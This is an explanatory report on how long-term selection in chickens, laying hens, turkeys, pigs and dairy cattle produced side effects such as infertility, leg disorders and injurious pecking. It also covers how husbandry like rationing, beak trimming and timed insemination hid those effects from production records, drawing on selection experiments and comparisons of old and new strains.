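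The Virginia researchers relaxed selection in both of their chicken lines from generation 44. Nine generations later the relaxed heavy males weighed 1,456 grams, 15% less than males from the line still under selection, and the relaxed light males weighed 204 grams, 52% more. The result for the heavy line is convincing, because the relaxed birds were also lighter than the heavy line had been in generation 41. It is less clear that the light line recovered. Its males had weighed 241 grams in generation 41, so most of the later gap may have arisen because the selected birds went on shrinking. (Yang and colleagues describe the light line as having reached a plateau after about 30 generations, which is hard to square with these weights.)

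DNA from the same birds gives some further support. In the light line, one stretch of chromosome 6 that lowers body weight rose in frequency from 0.77 to 0.98 between generations 41 and 53. In the relaxed birds, its frequency was only 0.16. With 10 fathers and 30 mothers a generation, chance alone would typically change such a frequency by about 0.16 in nine generations. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain a fall of 0.61, even given that the researchers searched the whole genome for such cases. They did not measure whether birds carrying this stretch survived or bred less well.

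Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of proxy optimization has no equivalent of this resistance. In a breeding line, a loss of fertility among the most extreme animals slows progress in the selected trait and can reverse it once selection stops. But this protects only traits that affect how many offspring an animal leaves in the experiment. Because the researchers bred each generation from young parents, DU6 mice could lose half their lifespan, and FL2 mice most of their later litters, without leaving fewer offspring in the experiment.

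### Lines that gained without much cost

FL1 and the Californian egg flock are both evidence against any rule that strong selection on one trait must damage the rest. Abplanalp notes that the flock doubled its egg number in its first ten generations while its general fitness improved. Both populations may have done well because they were selected for a part of reproduction, and an animal probably needs to be fairly healthy to produce twice the usual number of eggs or pups.

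Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*, go further, saying that only DU6 of the five selected Dummerstorf lines shows obvious harm to health, well-being or longevity. One of the other lines can run three times as far as the controls. But FL2's shorter life shows that substantial harm may not be obvious, and three of the four selected lines in the lifetime experiment had lower lifetime fertility than the control line.

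Evidence is also mixed for the theory that selected animals must take resources from somewhere else. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* surveys 21 comparisons of animals with different growth rates. If growth drew energy away from maintaining the body, the faster growers should have used less energy on maintenance, but about half of the comparisons found no difference, and in pigs the faster growers used more. In two pig experiments, selection for eating less at a given growth rate was accompanied by larger litters. In several mouse experiments, by contrast, the mice that ate more had larger litters or faster-growing young. Harmful side effects are common in selection experiments, but nobody could have predicted which ones would occur from the energy budget alone.

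### What small closed lines cannot show

Laboratory lines are small, and small populations lose genetic variation by chance. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, the size of an ideal randomly breeding population that would lose variation at the same rate. *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* estimates this size at about 32 for the heavy Virginia line. At that size, a line loses 1/64 of its remaining variation each generation, or about 57% over 53 generations. In the selected Dummerstorf lines, Palma-Vera and colleagues found that stretches where both copies of the DNA were identical covered 65% to 78% of the genome, compared with 45% in the larger control line.

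It is hard to say how much of the harm in a selected line comes from the selected trait, because inbreeding lowers fertility by itself and a comparison with a less inbred control line mixes the two effects. Several independent copies of each line would help, but most of these lines exist only once. FL1 and FL2 show how far two copies can differ.

Laboratory selection is also simpler than commercial breeding. The Virginia researchers selected only for weight, so the experiment is a good test of what happens to omitted traits but a poor predictor of results in a herd selected on a broad index. These lines also can't show whether a company would correct a problem it noticed.

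### Why commercial broilers have not reached a plateau

Commercial chickens now grow almost five times as fast as they did half a century ago, with no clear sign of a limit. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* notes that most experiments on vertebrates lasting more than 30 generations have not found a limit either. This is probably largely because many genes of small effect influence growth, so selection uses up the variation slowly. Even in the small Virginia lines, 29 of the heavy line's 44 founders and 30 of the light line's 51 still had descendants in generation 48 (Guo, Lillie and colleagues, 2019, *A genomic inference of the White Plymouth Rock genealogy*). Siegel and Honaker add that broiler breeders could draw on varied founding stocks, and that they cross different lines to produce the birds they sell. Crossing also hides much of the harm from inbreeding.

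Reports from the 1950s and 1960s of plateaus in commercial egg production proved premature. In *Selection Experiments in Poultry*, Maijala (1984) found that commercial hens had kept gaining about two eggs a year relative to unselected controls, while their survival had worsened or stayed the same. Maijala also mentioned undesired changes in the fertility of meat birds, whose growth had improved enormously.

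Feed rationing may be another reason why broilers have not reached a plateau. Fast-growing chickens eat so much that, as adults, they risk heart, skeletal and metabolic problems, so breeding companies publish feeding programmes that keep parent birds to a target weight. Without rationing, the birds with the largest appetites might leave fewer chicks, as the hens with the longest shanks did in California. Rationing would then weaken natural selection against rapid growth and let breeders continue past the point where an unrationed flock would have reached a plateau. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared rationed and unrationed broiler lines over many generations. If it is correct, steady progress in a commercial flock is poor evidence that the progress does the birds no harm.

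## Laying hens selected singly and in groups

A hen can have a good egg record while harming other hens. Most commercial hens live in groups, where one bird can keep another from the feeder, pull out her feathers or kill her. None of this lowers the aggressive hen's own egg count, and some of it may raise that count.

Breeders had a practical reason for overlooking the problem, since nobody can tell which hen in a group cage laid which egg. In Prosocial World's interview *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the Purdue University geneticist William Muir recalls that breeders therefore tested hens in single cages. Individual records also let them use the most advanced statistical method of the time for estimating breeding values. These records measured each hen's own output more accurately but no longer included her effect on other hens. If some of the genes that help a hen lay well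 alone also make her dangerous to other hens, selecting on these records will produce worse cage mates while recorded output keeps improving.

### Griffing's theory

Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, extended the usual genetic model to animals that affect one another. A bird's genes have a direct effect on its own performance and a social effect on the performance of each neighbour. In a cage of n birds, the total breeding value of one bird is

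T = D + (n − 1) × S

where D is its breeding value for its own performance and S its breeding value for the performance of each cage mate.

Suppose that hens in cages of nine lay 200 eggs a year each, and that a gene variant raises its carrier's output by 6 eggs but reduces each cage mate's by 1. A lone carrier lays 206 eggs and her eight cage mates lay 199 each. A breeder who selects on individual egg counts will choose the carrier, and in any mixed cage each carrier will lay 7 more eggs than each non-carrier. But the variant's total effect, T, is 6 − 8 = −2. Once every hen carries it, each gains 6 eggs and loses 8, so she lays 198. In single cages the same hens would lay 206 each, and the breeder would think the flock had improved.

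Choosing whole cages by their total output avoids this mistake, since a cage of nine carriers lays 1,782 eggs and a cage of nine non-carriers lays 1,800. The method works best when cage mates are related. If breeders fill cages at random, most cages contain a similar number of carriers and their totals hardly differ. Sisters tend to carry the same variants, so the totals differ more when each cage holds sisters.

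Individual selection does not always backfire. Among unrelated cage mates, it lowers the group's average only if

V + (n − 1) × C < 0

where V is the variance of the direct breeding values and C is their covariance with the social ones. C must therefore be negative enough, or the group large enough, to outweigh V. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, applied the theory to survival in hens that peck one another to death. With estimates from crossbred hens, they predicted that choosing individuals from unrelated groups would shorten survival by 8.1 days a generation. Choosing whole groups of half sisters would lengthen it by 17.5 days. With estimates from purebred hens, even individual selection in unrelated groups would add 9.7 days, because C was slightly positive. Their survey of other species found no consistent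 pattern. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, for example, so selecting mink with few bite marks should make them gentler.

Griffing's sequel, *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* (1968), showed that individual and group selection can both lead to a decline if the animals later live in groups of a different size. In cages of five, each hen loses only 4 eggs to her cagemates when all carry the variant in the example, so output rises to 202. A breeder who selected whole cages of five would therefore spread the variant and lower output on a farm with cages of nine. Testing hens alone is the extreme case of this mismatch in group size. The same problem arises when breeders test hens in small cages and farmers keep them in barns, although Ellen and colleagues think a bird's effect on each neighbour is probably weaker in a larger group.

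### Muir's experiment

In 1982, Muir began applying the theory to White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the results. Each cage held nine daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected the family as a whole according to its survival and egg production. The hens had intact beaks and lived in full light. Muir also maintained an unselected control line from the same stock in single-hen cages.

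| Yearly result in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day alive | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

"Eggs per hen housed" counts every hen placed in the cage, including those that die. Most of the improvement came from longer survival, which would have raised the count to about 181 even if the hens had kept laying at the old rate. Egg weight did not change. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of lay continued to rise by 4% a generation.

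By generation 6, the selected hens died no more often in groups than control hens did alone (9.1%). The control hens' solitary housing weakens this comparison, because it leaves open whether group cages had become safer for all hens between 1982 and the end of the experiment, for example through better feed or handling.

The same doubt applies to the speed of the response. Muir recalls in the interview that the response exceeded the selection differential in the early generations, which under the breeder's equation would require a heritability above 1. Social effects can in principle produce such a response, because each hen's genes affect nine birds, but a general improvement in conditions could too.

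### Comparison with a commercial strain

After seven generations the researchers compared the selected line, the control line and a newer sample of the commercial strain from which the control line came, housing hens of each in single cages and in cages of twelve. The company had kept selecting the commercial strain on records from single cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report that the commercial hens laid the most eggs when housed alone, followed by the selected line and then the control. In the twelve-hen cages the selected line laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in these cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of the selected hens.

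These figures are better evidence than the fall from 68% to 8.8%, because all three stocks lived in the same conditions at the same time. They put the benefit of group selection at 34 percentage points of mortality, which is smaller than the headline figure but still very large. They also suggest that selection in single cages had made the commercial strain much worse company, since its mortality was 35 points above the control's. That second inference is less secure. The company may have selected for other things as well, and a single strain can also change by chance. (Muir and colleagues put 20 years between the two commercial samples, which is hard to square with an experiment that began in 1982 and appeared in print in 1996.)

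The selected line descended from the older stock, and nobody tried group selection on the newer commercial hens. So the experiment shows that breeders could have avoided the deterioration, but not how quickly they could have reversed it.

The selected hens also had better plumage than the other two stocks, but body weight did not differ significantly. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) counted the fewest fights and threats among selected hens in the twelve-hen cages and the most among commercial hens. But when they staged contests between pairs of birds, selected hens were no less aggressive than control hens, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them.

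The researchers then exposed the hens to cold at 33 weeks of age and to heat at 44 weeks. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, found that fewer selected hens died in the heat than control or commercial hens when all were in group cages. The selected hens' egg production also held up better than the control line's and, in some cases, the commercial strain's. Muir and colleagues interpret this as a sign of general robustness, but the advantage could also come from having less harmful cage mates, since hens that have been pecked for months may cope badly with heat for that reason alone. The selected hens had no such advantage in antibody response. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), a further paper in the series, reports that all three stocks responded similarly to an injection of sheep red blood cells.

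### What made the difference

Muir compared his group-selected hens with a commercial strain selected in single cages. The two breeding programs differed in where the hens lived during testing, whether breeders judged hens or families, and how much survival counted, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Popular accounts describe a simpler comparison. Prosocial World's introduction to the interview describes Muir breeding one line from the best layer in each group cage and ending up with a strain of bullies. Muir's papers describe no such line, and in the interview he explains that breeders could not tell which hen in a group cage had laid an egg.

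Muir's later experiments with Japanese quail come closer to doing so. In one that Ellen and colleagues describe, two lines were selected for body weight in the same way, in groups of 16, and differed only in whether the birds lived with relatives or with unrelated birds. Weight rose by about 6.5 grams a generation in the family groups and by about 0.65 grams in the mixed groups, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Mortality was 6.6% in the family groups and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The quail had individual records, so breeders do not have to select whole groups. They need a score that includes a bird's effect on its neighbours, and a bird's own weight includes some of that effect when its neighbours share its genes.

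In another quail experiment, all the birds lived in mixed groups, and Muir estimated direct and social breeding values separately. After six generations of selection on the total breeding value, which combines the two, weight rose significantly and mortality fell slightly. Under selection on the direct value alone, weight fell slightly but not significantly, and mortality rose. The improvement from using both values was smaller than theory predicted. Muir and colleagues attribute the shortfall mostly to errors in the estimated genetic variances and covariances. Selection with family groups doesn't require these estimates.

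The popular claim that good layers are bullies is less certain. Ian Duncan of the University of Guelph, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, regarded severe pecking more as "a feeding mechanism gone wrong" than as aggression. The staged contests fit this view, since the selected line did less harm in its cages without becoming less aggressive elsewhere. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites work in which selecting poultry for juvenile weight reduced aggression. Group selection had the practical advantage that Muir didn't need to know why hens harmed each other. Breeders can also select against pecking directly, and one such experiment reduced it within three generations, but this requires watching thousands of hens.

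The size of the effect depended on the hens' intact beaks and the bright light. Commercial farms usually trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights, which prevented most of these deaths. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites mortality of 22% to 37% in crossbred hens with intact beaks and 2% to 3% in trimmed hens of the same crosses. So a company that looked only at deaths on its customers' farms would have seen little sign of how much harm its hens could do to each other.

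### Hens fitted to the cage

Muir concluded from the fall in mortality that group selection had improved the hens' well-being. It surely had, compared with unselected hens in the same cages. But Muir took the cage as given and bred hens to suit it. Conventional cages common in the United States gave each hen 412 to 438 square centimetres, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper, with nowhere to nest or dust-bathe.

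Muir and colleagues take this objection seriously. They consider a breeder who selects hens that no longer dust-bathe, so that a cage without dust does not seem to deprive them of anything. The hens might still want to dust-bathe but do it less, and they would lose a defence against parasites. Better social behaviour might also let farmers put more birds in a cage, but Muir and colleagues reject the idea that an animal's ability to cope justifies extreme conditions.

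Even under group selection, a family's egg production and survival are still proxies for the hens' welfare. Selecting on them works against harm that kills a cage mate or stops her laying, but a frustrated hen who lives and lays normally scores as well as a contented one. Breeders would have to measure frustration separately to select against it.

Some evidence suggests the benefit extended beyond cages. Muir and colleagues mention preliminary observations in which the selected hens also behaved better in large floor pens. But Griffing's result about group size means that breeders cannot assume the benefit will generally carry over to larger groups.

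### Later attempts and commercial testing

Muir's result was harder to use because farm hens are usually crosses between separately bred lines. When breeders crossed the selected line with a commercial one, the offspring's mortality and aggression were closer to those of the commercial line. The evidence is only a 1998 personal communication that Muir and colleagues cite. If this result is typical, companies need to select both parent lines for their social effects or judge groups of crossbred hens directly.

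Ellen and colleagues report on six generations of selection in a breeding company's ordinary operations. The candidates were housed alone, and the breeders chose among them by how long their relatives survived in family cages with intact beaks. Hens of the high-survival line outlived control hens by 13 days in the first generation and by 19 in the sixth, but in the fifth they died 12 days sooner. Muir's hens, by comparison, had gained 179 days in four generations. The gains were smaller partly because survival records arrive late in a hen's life, and the company had to mate its birds before most of them were available. Selection intensity was between 0.09 and 0.52, weaker than breeding from the better half of the candidates. Survival also depended heavily on the surroundings, differing by 20% between two locations for hens of the same generation. The selected hens did become less fearful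 and had fewer wounds on their combs and toes.

In *Genomic prediction of survival time in a population of brown laying hens* (2016), Alemu, Calus and colleagues described genetic improvement of survival as challenging, even with social effects in the model.

Companies have had more success with a simpler method, which some adopted for unrelated reasons. They test a rooster by housing his daughters together, so his score includes the effects the daughters have on one another. Muir says in the interview that one large company copied this practice from maize breeders, who judge whole rows of plants because single plants vary too much. According to Muir, the company was about to switch to individual cages so it could use the newer statistical method, and Muir warned it not to. Muir is an interested party, but if the story is accurate, the company nearly adopted a more precise measurement that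 would have missed the daughters' effects on one another.

Osorio-Gallardo and Bijma (2025), in *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis*, analysed tests of this kind by the breeding company Hendrix Genetics, covering 111,761 crossbred hens, daughters of 2,104 roosters, on 20 farms between 2014 and 2021. At 70 weeks of age, 94% of the hens were alive. Breeding values for feather damage had an accuracy of about 0.6, and the inherited differences were large enough that an improvement of three genetic standard deviations would remove all but the non-genetic part of the damage. Some companies already include feather condition in their selection indexes. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists laying performance and mortality separately for single cages, group cages and practical conditions, so that programme no longer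 relies on single-cage records alone.

The high survival is encouraging, but we can't tell from these data how much is due to breeding and how much to management. Evidence from other hens with intact beaks is mixed. *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers* found average mortality of only 3.0% in 39 Norwegian flocks, possibly partly because the flocks were small. In *Can Non-Beak Treated Hens be Kept in Commercial Furnished Cages?*, a trial of two commercial strains, hens with intact beaks had worse plumage than treated hens, and the researchers had to cull whole cages of them. One strain also had higher mortality, though the farm's management may have suited the other strain better.

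Results in pigs are at an earlier stage. Ellen and colleagues describe one generation of selection for pigs' social effects on growth, which reduced ear biting and tail damage but did not change growth. Muir recalls that the pig company Newsham Hybrids made rapid progress with group selection until new owners dropped the selected lines, because these pigs got beaten up when farmers mixed them with others. More recently, *Using social interaction models for genetic analysis of skin damage in gilts* found that accounting for social effects tripled the share of variation in skin damage that breeders could select on, but nobody has yet confirmed that selecting on these estimates reduces the damage.

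## Old and new strains compared: what husbandry concealed

Farm records mix genetic change with changes in feed, housing and medicine over the same years. Researchers can isolate the genetic change by raising an old control line and a modern strain in the same conditions. By giving some animals of each strain the old feed and the rest modern feed, they can also measure how much the change in feed contributed.

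Old and new broiler strains can be compared because the University of Georgia has kept a line, the Athens-Canadian Randombred Control, without selection. It descends from a flock that Canadian researchers assembled in Ottawa in 1957 from three commercial meat strains and one experimental strain.

### Broilers from 1957 on old and new feed

Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues (1994), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers*, raised the Georgia birds and a 1991 commercial strain in 32 floor pens. Half of each strain ate feed typical of 1957, and the other half ate feed typical of 1991. At 42 days, the Georgia birds on 1957 feed averaged 508 grams, while the 1991 strain on 1991 feed averaged 2,132 grams.

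Havenstein's group later repeated the comparison with a 2001 strain, the Ross 308, in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003). These are the average weights at 42 days:

| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed | Gain from feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g | 39 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g | 546 g |
| Difference between strains | 1,587 g | 2,094 g | |

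Chickens of the 1957 strain on 1957 feed and modern chickens on 2001 feed differ in weight by 2,133 grams. The genetic difference accounts for 74% of this gap when both strains eat the 1957 feed and 98% when both eat the 2001 feed. The average, 86%, agrees with the usual statement that genes account for 85 to 90% of the improvement. But no single share is correct, because modern feed did very little for the 1957 strain and about 500 grams of the gain required both the new genes and the new feed.

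The saving in feed was also large. A modern bird on modern feed ate about 2.7 kilograms to reach 1,815 grams in 32 days, whereas the old bird on old feed would have needed about 8 kilograms and 101 days.

A trial at the University of Alberta added a strain unselected since 1978. Researchers raised 180 chicks each of a 1957 strain, the 1978 strain and a 2005 Ross 308, all on modern feed. At 42 days the birds weighed 586 grams, 1,205 grams and about 2,780 grams, respectively. Genetic change alone had therefore raised weight by about 3.5% a year up to 1978 and 3.1% a year after that. The main breast muscle was no larger for the bird's size in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 one, but by 2005 its share of the body had grown by 79% in males and 85% in females. Over roughly the same period, Americans had switched from buying whole chickens to buying parts and processed meat, so breeders probably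 changed what they selected for.

All three comparisons depend on the same 1957 stock, so they are less independent than they look. However, the stock seems to have changed little. At 42 days, the Alberta birds were about 45 grams lighter than their ancestors had been in 1959, a trivial difference compared with two kilograms.

### Deaths and leg disorders

In the first comparison, 9.1% of the 1991 birds died by 42 days, compared with 3.3% of the 1957 birds. Most of the old strain's deaths came in the first three weeks, while most of the modern strain's came later, from "flip-over" (sudden death) and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *Rapid growth problems* (1998) classes both as cardiovascular disease and attributes them to selection for muscle combined with a rich diet.

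The researchers also X-rayed the birds for tibial dyschondroplasia, a disorder in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. About 1.2% of the 1957 birds had it on either feed. Among the 1991 birds, 25.6% had it on the old feed and 48.6% on the new. Modern feed nearly doubled the disorder, but only in birds whose genes already made them prone to it. A study that tested only the modern birds, or tested both strains only on modern feed, would have found just one of these two causes.

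Mortality was low in both strains in the 2001 comparison, but the modern strain's was still about twice the old strain's. In 1991 it had been nearly three times as high. Breeders may have improved survival between the trials, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the trials took place years apart and used modern strains from different breeding programmes.

A broiler's risk of dying depends on more than its growth rate. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* finds that slower-growing broilers generally die less often, but it also describes a trial in which one of three fast-growing strains and a slower-growing strain both survived better than the other two fast-growing strains.

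By contrast, the industry's own history, *Minimizing losses in poultry breeding and production* (Flock, Laughlin and Bentley, 2006), describes a "remarkable record in reducing mortality" and credits disease control, nutrition, husbandry and selection together. Both accounts can be true. Fewer chickens may die on farms than in the 1950s even though a modern broiler is more likely to die than a 1957 bird in the same shed. Farm mortality figures alone would not show this difference between the strains.

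### How better husbandry keeps a record flat

Brito, Bédère and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic selection of high-yielding dairy cattle toward sustainable farming systems*, give the standard equation that animal breeders use for recorded performance:

P = G + E

P is recorded performance, G is additive genetic merit, and E is the effect of the environment, including husbandry. If G falls and E rises by the same amount, P does not change.

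Suppose 30% of the eligible cows in a herd become pregnant in each three-week period. Selection for milk lowers the genetic part of this rate by 0.3 percentage points a year, and better management raises the rate by the same amount.

| | Genetic change | Change from management | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Year 15 | −4.5 | +4.5 | 30% |
| Year 30 | −9 | +9 | 30% |
| Year 40, if management stops improving in year 30 | −12 | +9 | 27% |
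| Year 40, if management returns to its original standard | −12 | 0 | 18% |

The record looks healthy for thirty years. The rate begins to fall when management stops improving, so anyone who looks for a change in year 30 will find one in management, not in breeding. By year 40 the visible loss is 3 points, but the genetic loss is 12. The last row shows how much farmers now depend on their husbandry. They could lose that support if feed became expensive or a government banned a drug.

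Breeders can estimate G separately by comparing related animals that share a herd and a season. But somebody has to record the trait and do the calculation, and US evaluators did not do this for cows' pregnancy rate until 2003.

The equation also assumes that the effects of genes and environment add up. The broiler weights show how badly this assumption can fail over a large genetic change, since the same switch in feed added 39 grams to one strain and 546 to the other.

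### Fertility in American and Irish cows

Fertility in American Holsteins fell too far for management to hide it completely. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that between 1964 and 2004 annual milk yield rose by 79%, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. The University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, under the same management as a line selected for milk. Fertility fell only in the selected line, so Ma and colleagues conclude that selection caused the decline. Without the unselected line, people could still have blamed bigger herds or poorer care.

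The unselected cows' milk yield did not rise either. Yet *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* (Oltenacu and Broom, 2010) attributes only 56% of the national gain between 1957 and 2007 to genetics. The unselected cows, like the 1957 broilers, may have been unable to make much use of better feed.

The recorded pregnancy rate has improved since about 2000, when breeders began to take fertility into account. Brito and colleagues separated the genetic and environmental trends and found that most of the improvement appears to be environmental. Genetic merit has risen only slightly, and they expect it to take several generations to regain its original level, even with DNA data. The recorded rate can therefore be as misleading when it recovers as when it stays flat. The Holstein average was 32.19% in the December 2025 evaluation, according to *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)*,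 a page from CDCB, the body that publishes US dairy evaluations. That figure alone does not show how much of the improvement is genetic. In the Israeli herds, by contrast, a poorer environment probably hid a genetic improvement.

Irish dairy cows became less fertile after farmers imported North American genes without the husbandry that went with them. Butler and Moore (2018), in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, write that breeders once believed better management could make up for declining genetic merit for fertility, a belief they call "in hindsight, not true". Between 1990 and 2001, the share of Holstein genes in the Irish herd rose from 8% to 63%, largely through North American stock. The proportion of first inseminations that led to a calf fell from 55% to 44%. The North American stock came from a system that fed cows energy-dense rations indoors,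 and Irish grass could not supply enough energy for the milk they were bred to produce. Other changes on Irish farms may have contributed to the decline, but side-by-side trials in Ireland and New Zealand also found that cows of New Zealand ancestry reproduced better on pasture than North American ones.

### The main compensations

In their lecture slides *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco describe selection as an optimization in which some traits improve, others get worse, and management compensates for the declines. Some of the examples below come from their list.

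| What farmers do | Inherited problem it offsets | What ordinary records then miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ration the feed of broiler parents | Excessive appetite | How fat and infertile fully fed adults would become |
| Control the hours of light | Excessive appetite and rapid early growth | How many birds would fall ill or go lame if they could eat all day |
| Inseminate cows on a hormonal timetable | Weak or missing signs of heat | Which cows would fail to conceive without hormones |
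| Give antibiotics | Lower resistance to disease | How often untreated animals would fall ill |
| Trim beaks | Harmful pecking | How often birds peck one another |

Rationing hides the excessive appetite especially well. Farmers slaughter ordinary broilers at around six weeks, before they could become obese adults. The parent birds do reach adulthood, but they never get as much food as they want. Farmers have had to ration more strictly as growth potential has increased. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that the parent birds' body fat has fallen by about half in thirty years, through stricter rationing and selection for lean growth. This loss of fat may itself now require farmers to change how they feed the birds.

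Timed insemination can make fertility problems harder to correct as well as harder to detect. Hormone injections make a cow ovulate on schedule, so farmers don't have to watch for heat. According to *Effect of synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits* (2021), cows with good and poor genetics for fertility then have similar records, which makes it harder for breeders to tell them apart. If so, even the genetic part of Brito and colleagues' split may be somewhat distorted, since evaluators estimate it from such records.

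Butler and Moore describe two groups of Irish cows with similar genetic merit for milk but good or poor merit for fertility. In the poor group, 36% of recorded heats were silent or not followed by ovulation, compared with 2% in the good group. Under timed insemination, a silent heat matters little to the farmer. Lucy, a researcher in dairy reproduction, points out that a cow in such a system can become pregnant without showing heat, but still considers the current fertility measures valid. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* gives some support for that view. In the herds it describes, which managed all their cows the same way, first-calf cows in the best genetic quarter for fertility conceived 30 days sooner than those in the worst.

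The evidence that husbandry concealed a side effect of breeding is weakest for antibiotics. Misztal and Lourenco list them as an answer to broilers' increased susceptibility to disease but give no figures. Qureshi and Havenstein (1994), in *A comparison of the immune performance of a 1991 commercial broiler*, found the highest antibody production in 1957 males on 1957 feed. *Accumulation of genetic variants associated with immunity* identifies variants in modern broilers that should favour growth over immune function, but this is predicted from DNA. Farmers also used antibiotics to cope with crowding, and nobody has measured how much of the need for them was genetic.

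Beak trimming is much better documented. In the crossbred hens described earlier, it prevented most deaths. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, that trimming does not prevent injurious pecking in turkeys and only reduces the damage. Trimming therefore lowers recorded deaths without changing how the birds behave.

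### Turkeys and permanent compensation

Everyone in the turkey industry knew that the males had become too heavy to mate, so artificial insemination did not conceal the problem. But it weakened natural selection against further increases in weight, because the heaviest males could now have as many offspring as lighter ones.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that artificial insemination "cannot be avoided under current production systems". They associate insemination and semen collection with handling stress, bone and soft-tissue injuries and reproductive disorders, and also with hunger, because staff withhold feed from the males before collection. To limit the harm, they recommend withholding feed for no more than six hours, inseminating hens only once they are sexually mature, and having the same trained people do the work so that the birds get used to them.

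Nielsen and colleagues are much less resigned to the other compensations. They think farmers can phase out beak and toe trimming once the birds have more space and better surroundings. They also recommend ending the strict rationing of breeding males, which can get as little as 80% of what they would eat, and suggest bulking out the feed with fibre instead. Farmers can make these changes with today's turkeys, but restoring natural mating would require changing the birds themselves, and breeders would presumably have to give up a good deal of weight to do it. Nielsen and colleagues do want breeders to put less emphasis on weight gain and more on leg health, but this would probably not be enough to bring back natural mating.

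### Remedy or delay

Some practices that compensate for the side effects of breeding would be useful even without those side effects. Fans and sprinklers make a hot cow more comfortable whatever her genes, and timed insemination saves labour in large herds even when the cows are fertile. An animal that needs better care than its ancestors did is also acceptable in principle, if farmers can reliably provide the care and the gain in production pays for it.

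A single improvement in husbandry can offset a genetic decline indefinitely if the decline has stopped. But if selection continues to push the trait down, husbandry has to improve every year to keep the recorded trait from falling, as in the example of the cows. Oltenacu and Broom make a similar point about feed, which can restore an animal's fitness only until its resources run short again. Misztal and Lourenco believe that genomic selection has already made the decline too fast for management to match.

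These measures also harm the birds. Rationing prevents obesity by keeping birds hungry, and beak trimming prevents deaths by injuring every bird in the flock. Both can look like complete solutions in figures for mortality and output, because those figures don't measure hunger or injury.

According to Misztal and Lourenco's outline, breeders began selecting on many traits after some declines had become too hard for management to offset. This suggests that successful management delayed the genetic remedy, though the outline is a brief industry history and does not test cause and effect. Breeders can combine management with selection if they keep measuring the underlying trait. Siegel (2019) reports breeding-company data on five limb disorders in three broiler lines, with well over a million birds in each. Over 11 to 14 years of direct selection, four of the disorders became less common and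 the fifth did not get worse, although most had low heritability. A lighting programme might have reduced lameness on farms over the same years, but it would not have changed the genes the birds passed on to their chicks.

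## Which side effects were foreseen and how long recognition took

The best evidence of whether anyone foresaw a harm is dated documents, such as papers, reviews and official reports. Trials comparing old and new strains can show that breeding caused the harm, but not whether anyone expected it.

A single figure for the detection lag combines the time it takes for somebody to report the harm, for others to accept that selection causes it, and for breeders to change what they select for. A long wait for the first report suggests that people could not predict or notice the harm, while a long wait for breeders to change suggests that their incentives delayed them.

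### Dates for seven harms

According to EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the influence of genetic parameters on the welfare* (2010), broiler breeders selected only for live weight in 1960 and had included many traits for only "the past 20 years or so". Most of the other dates below come from Rauw and colleagues' review, which cites over 100 publications. The rest come from Groen Kennisnet and from Pym's *Commercial selection for meat and egg production*. "By" marks a year in which a source already treats the matter as settled, so the true date may be earlier.

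| Harm | Intensive selection begins | First warning or report | Cause generally accepted | Objective changed | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fertility in meat chickens | 1950s | 1963 | By 1983 | By 2010 in male lines, undated in female lines | Rauw and colleagues; EFSA |
| Leg disorders in broilers | 1950s | 1978 | By 1998 | About 1990 | Rauw and colleagues; EFSA |
| Ascites in broilers at low altitude | 1950s | About 1980 | Between the 1980s and 1998 | About 2000 | Rauw and colleagues; Groen Kennisnet; EFSA; Pym |
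| Deep pectoral myopathy, a breast muscle disease of broilers | 1950s | 1984 | By 2000 | No date known | EFSA |
| Weaker antibody response in broilers | 1950s | 1992 | By 1998 | By 2010 | Rauw and colleagues; EFSA |
| Infertility in dairy cows | 1960s | Between 1975 and 1981 | About 2000 | From about 2000 | Rauw and colleagues; Groen Kennisnet |
| Leg weakness in pigs | 1960s | 1983 | By 1998 | By 1998 | Rauw and colleagues |

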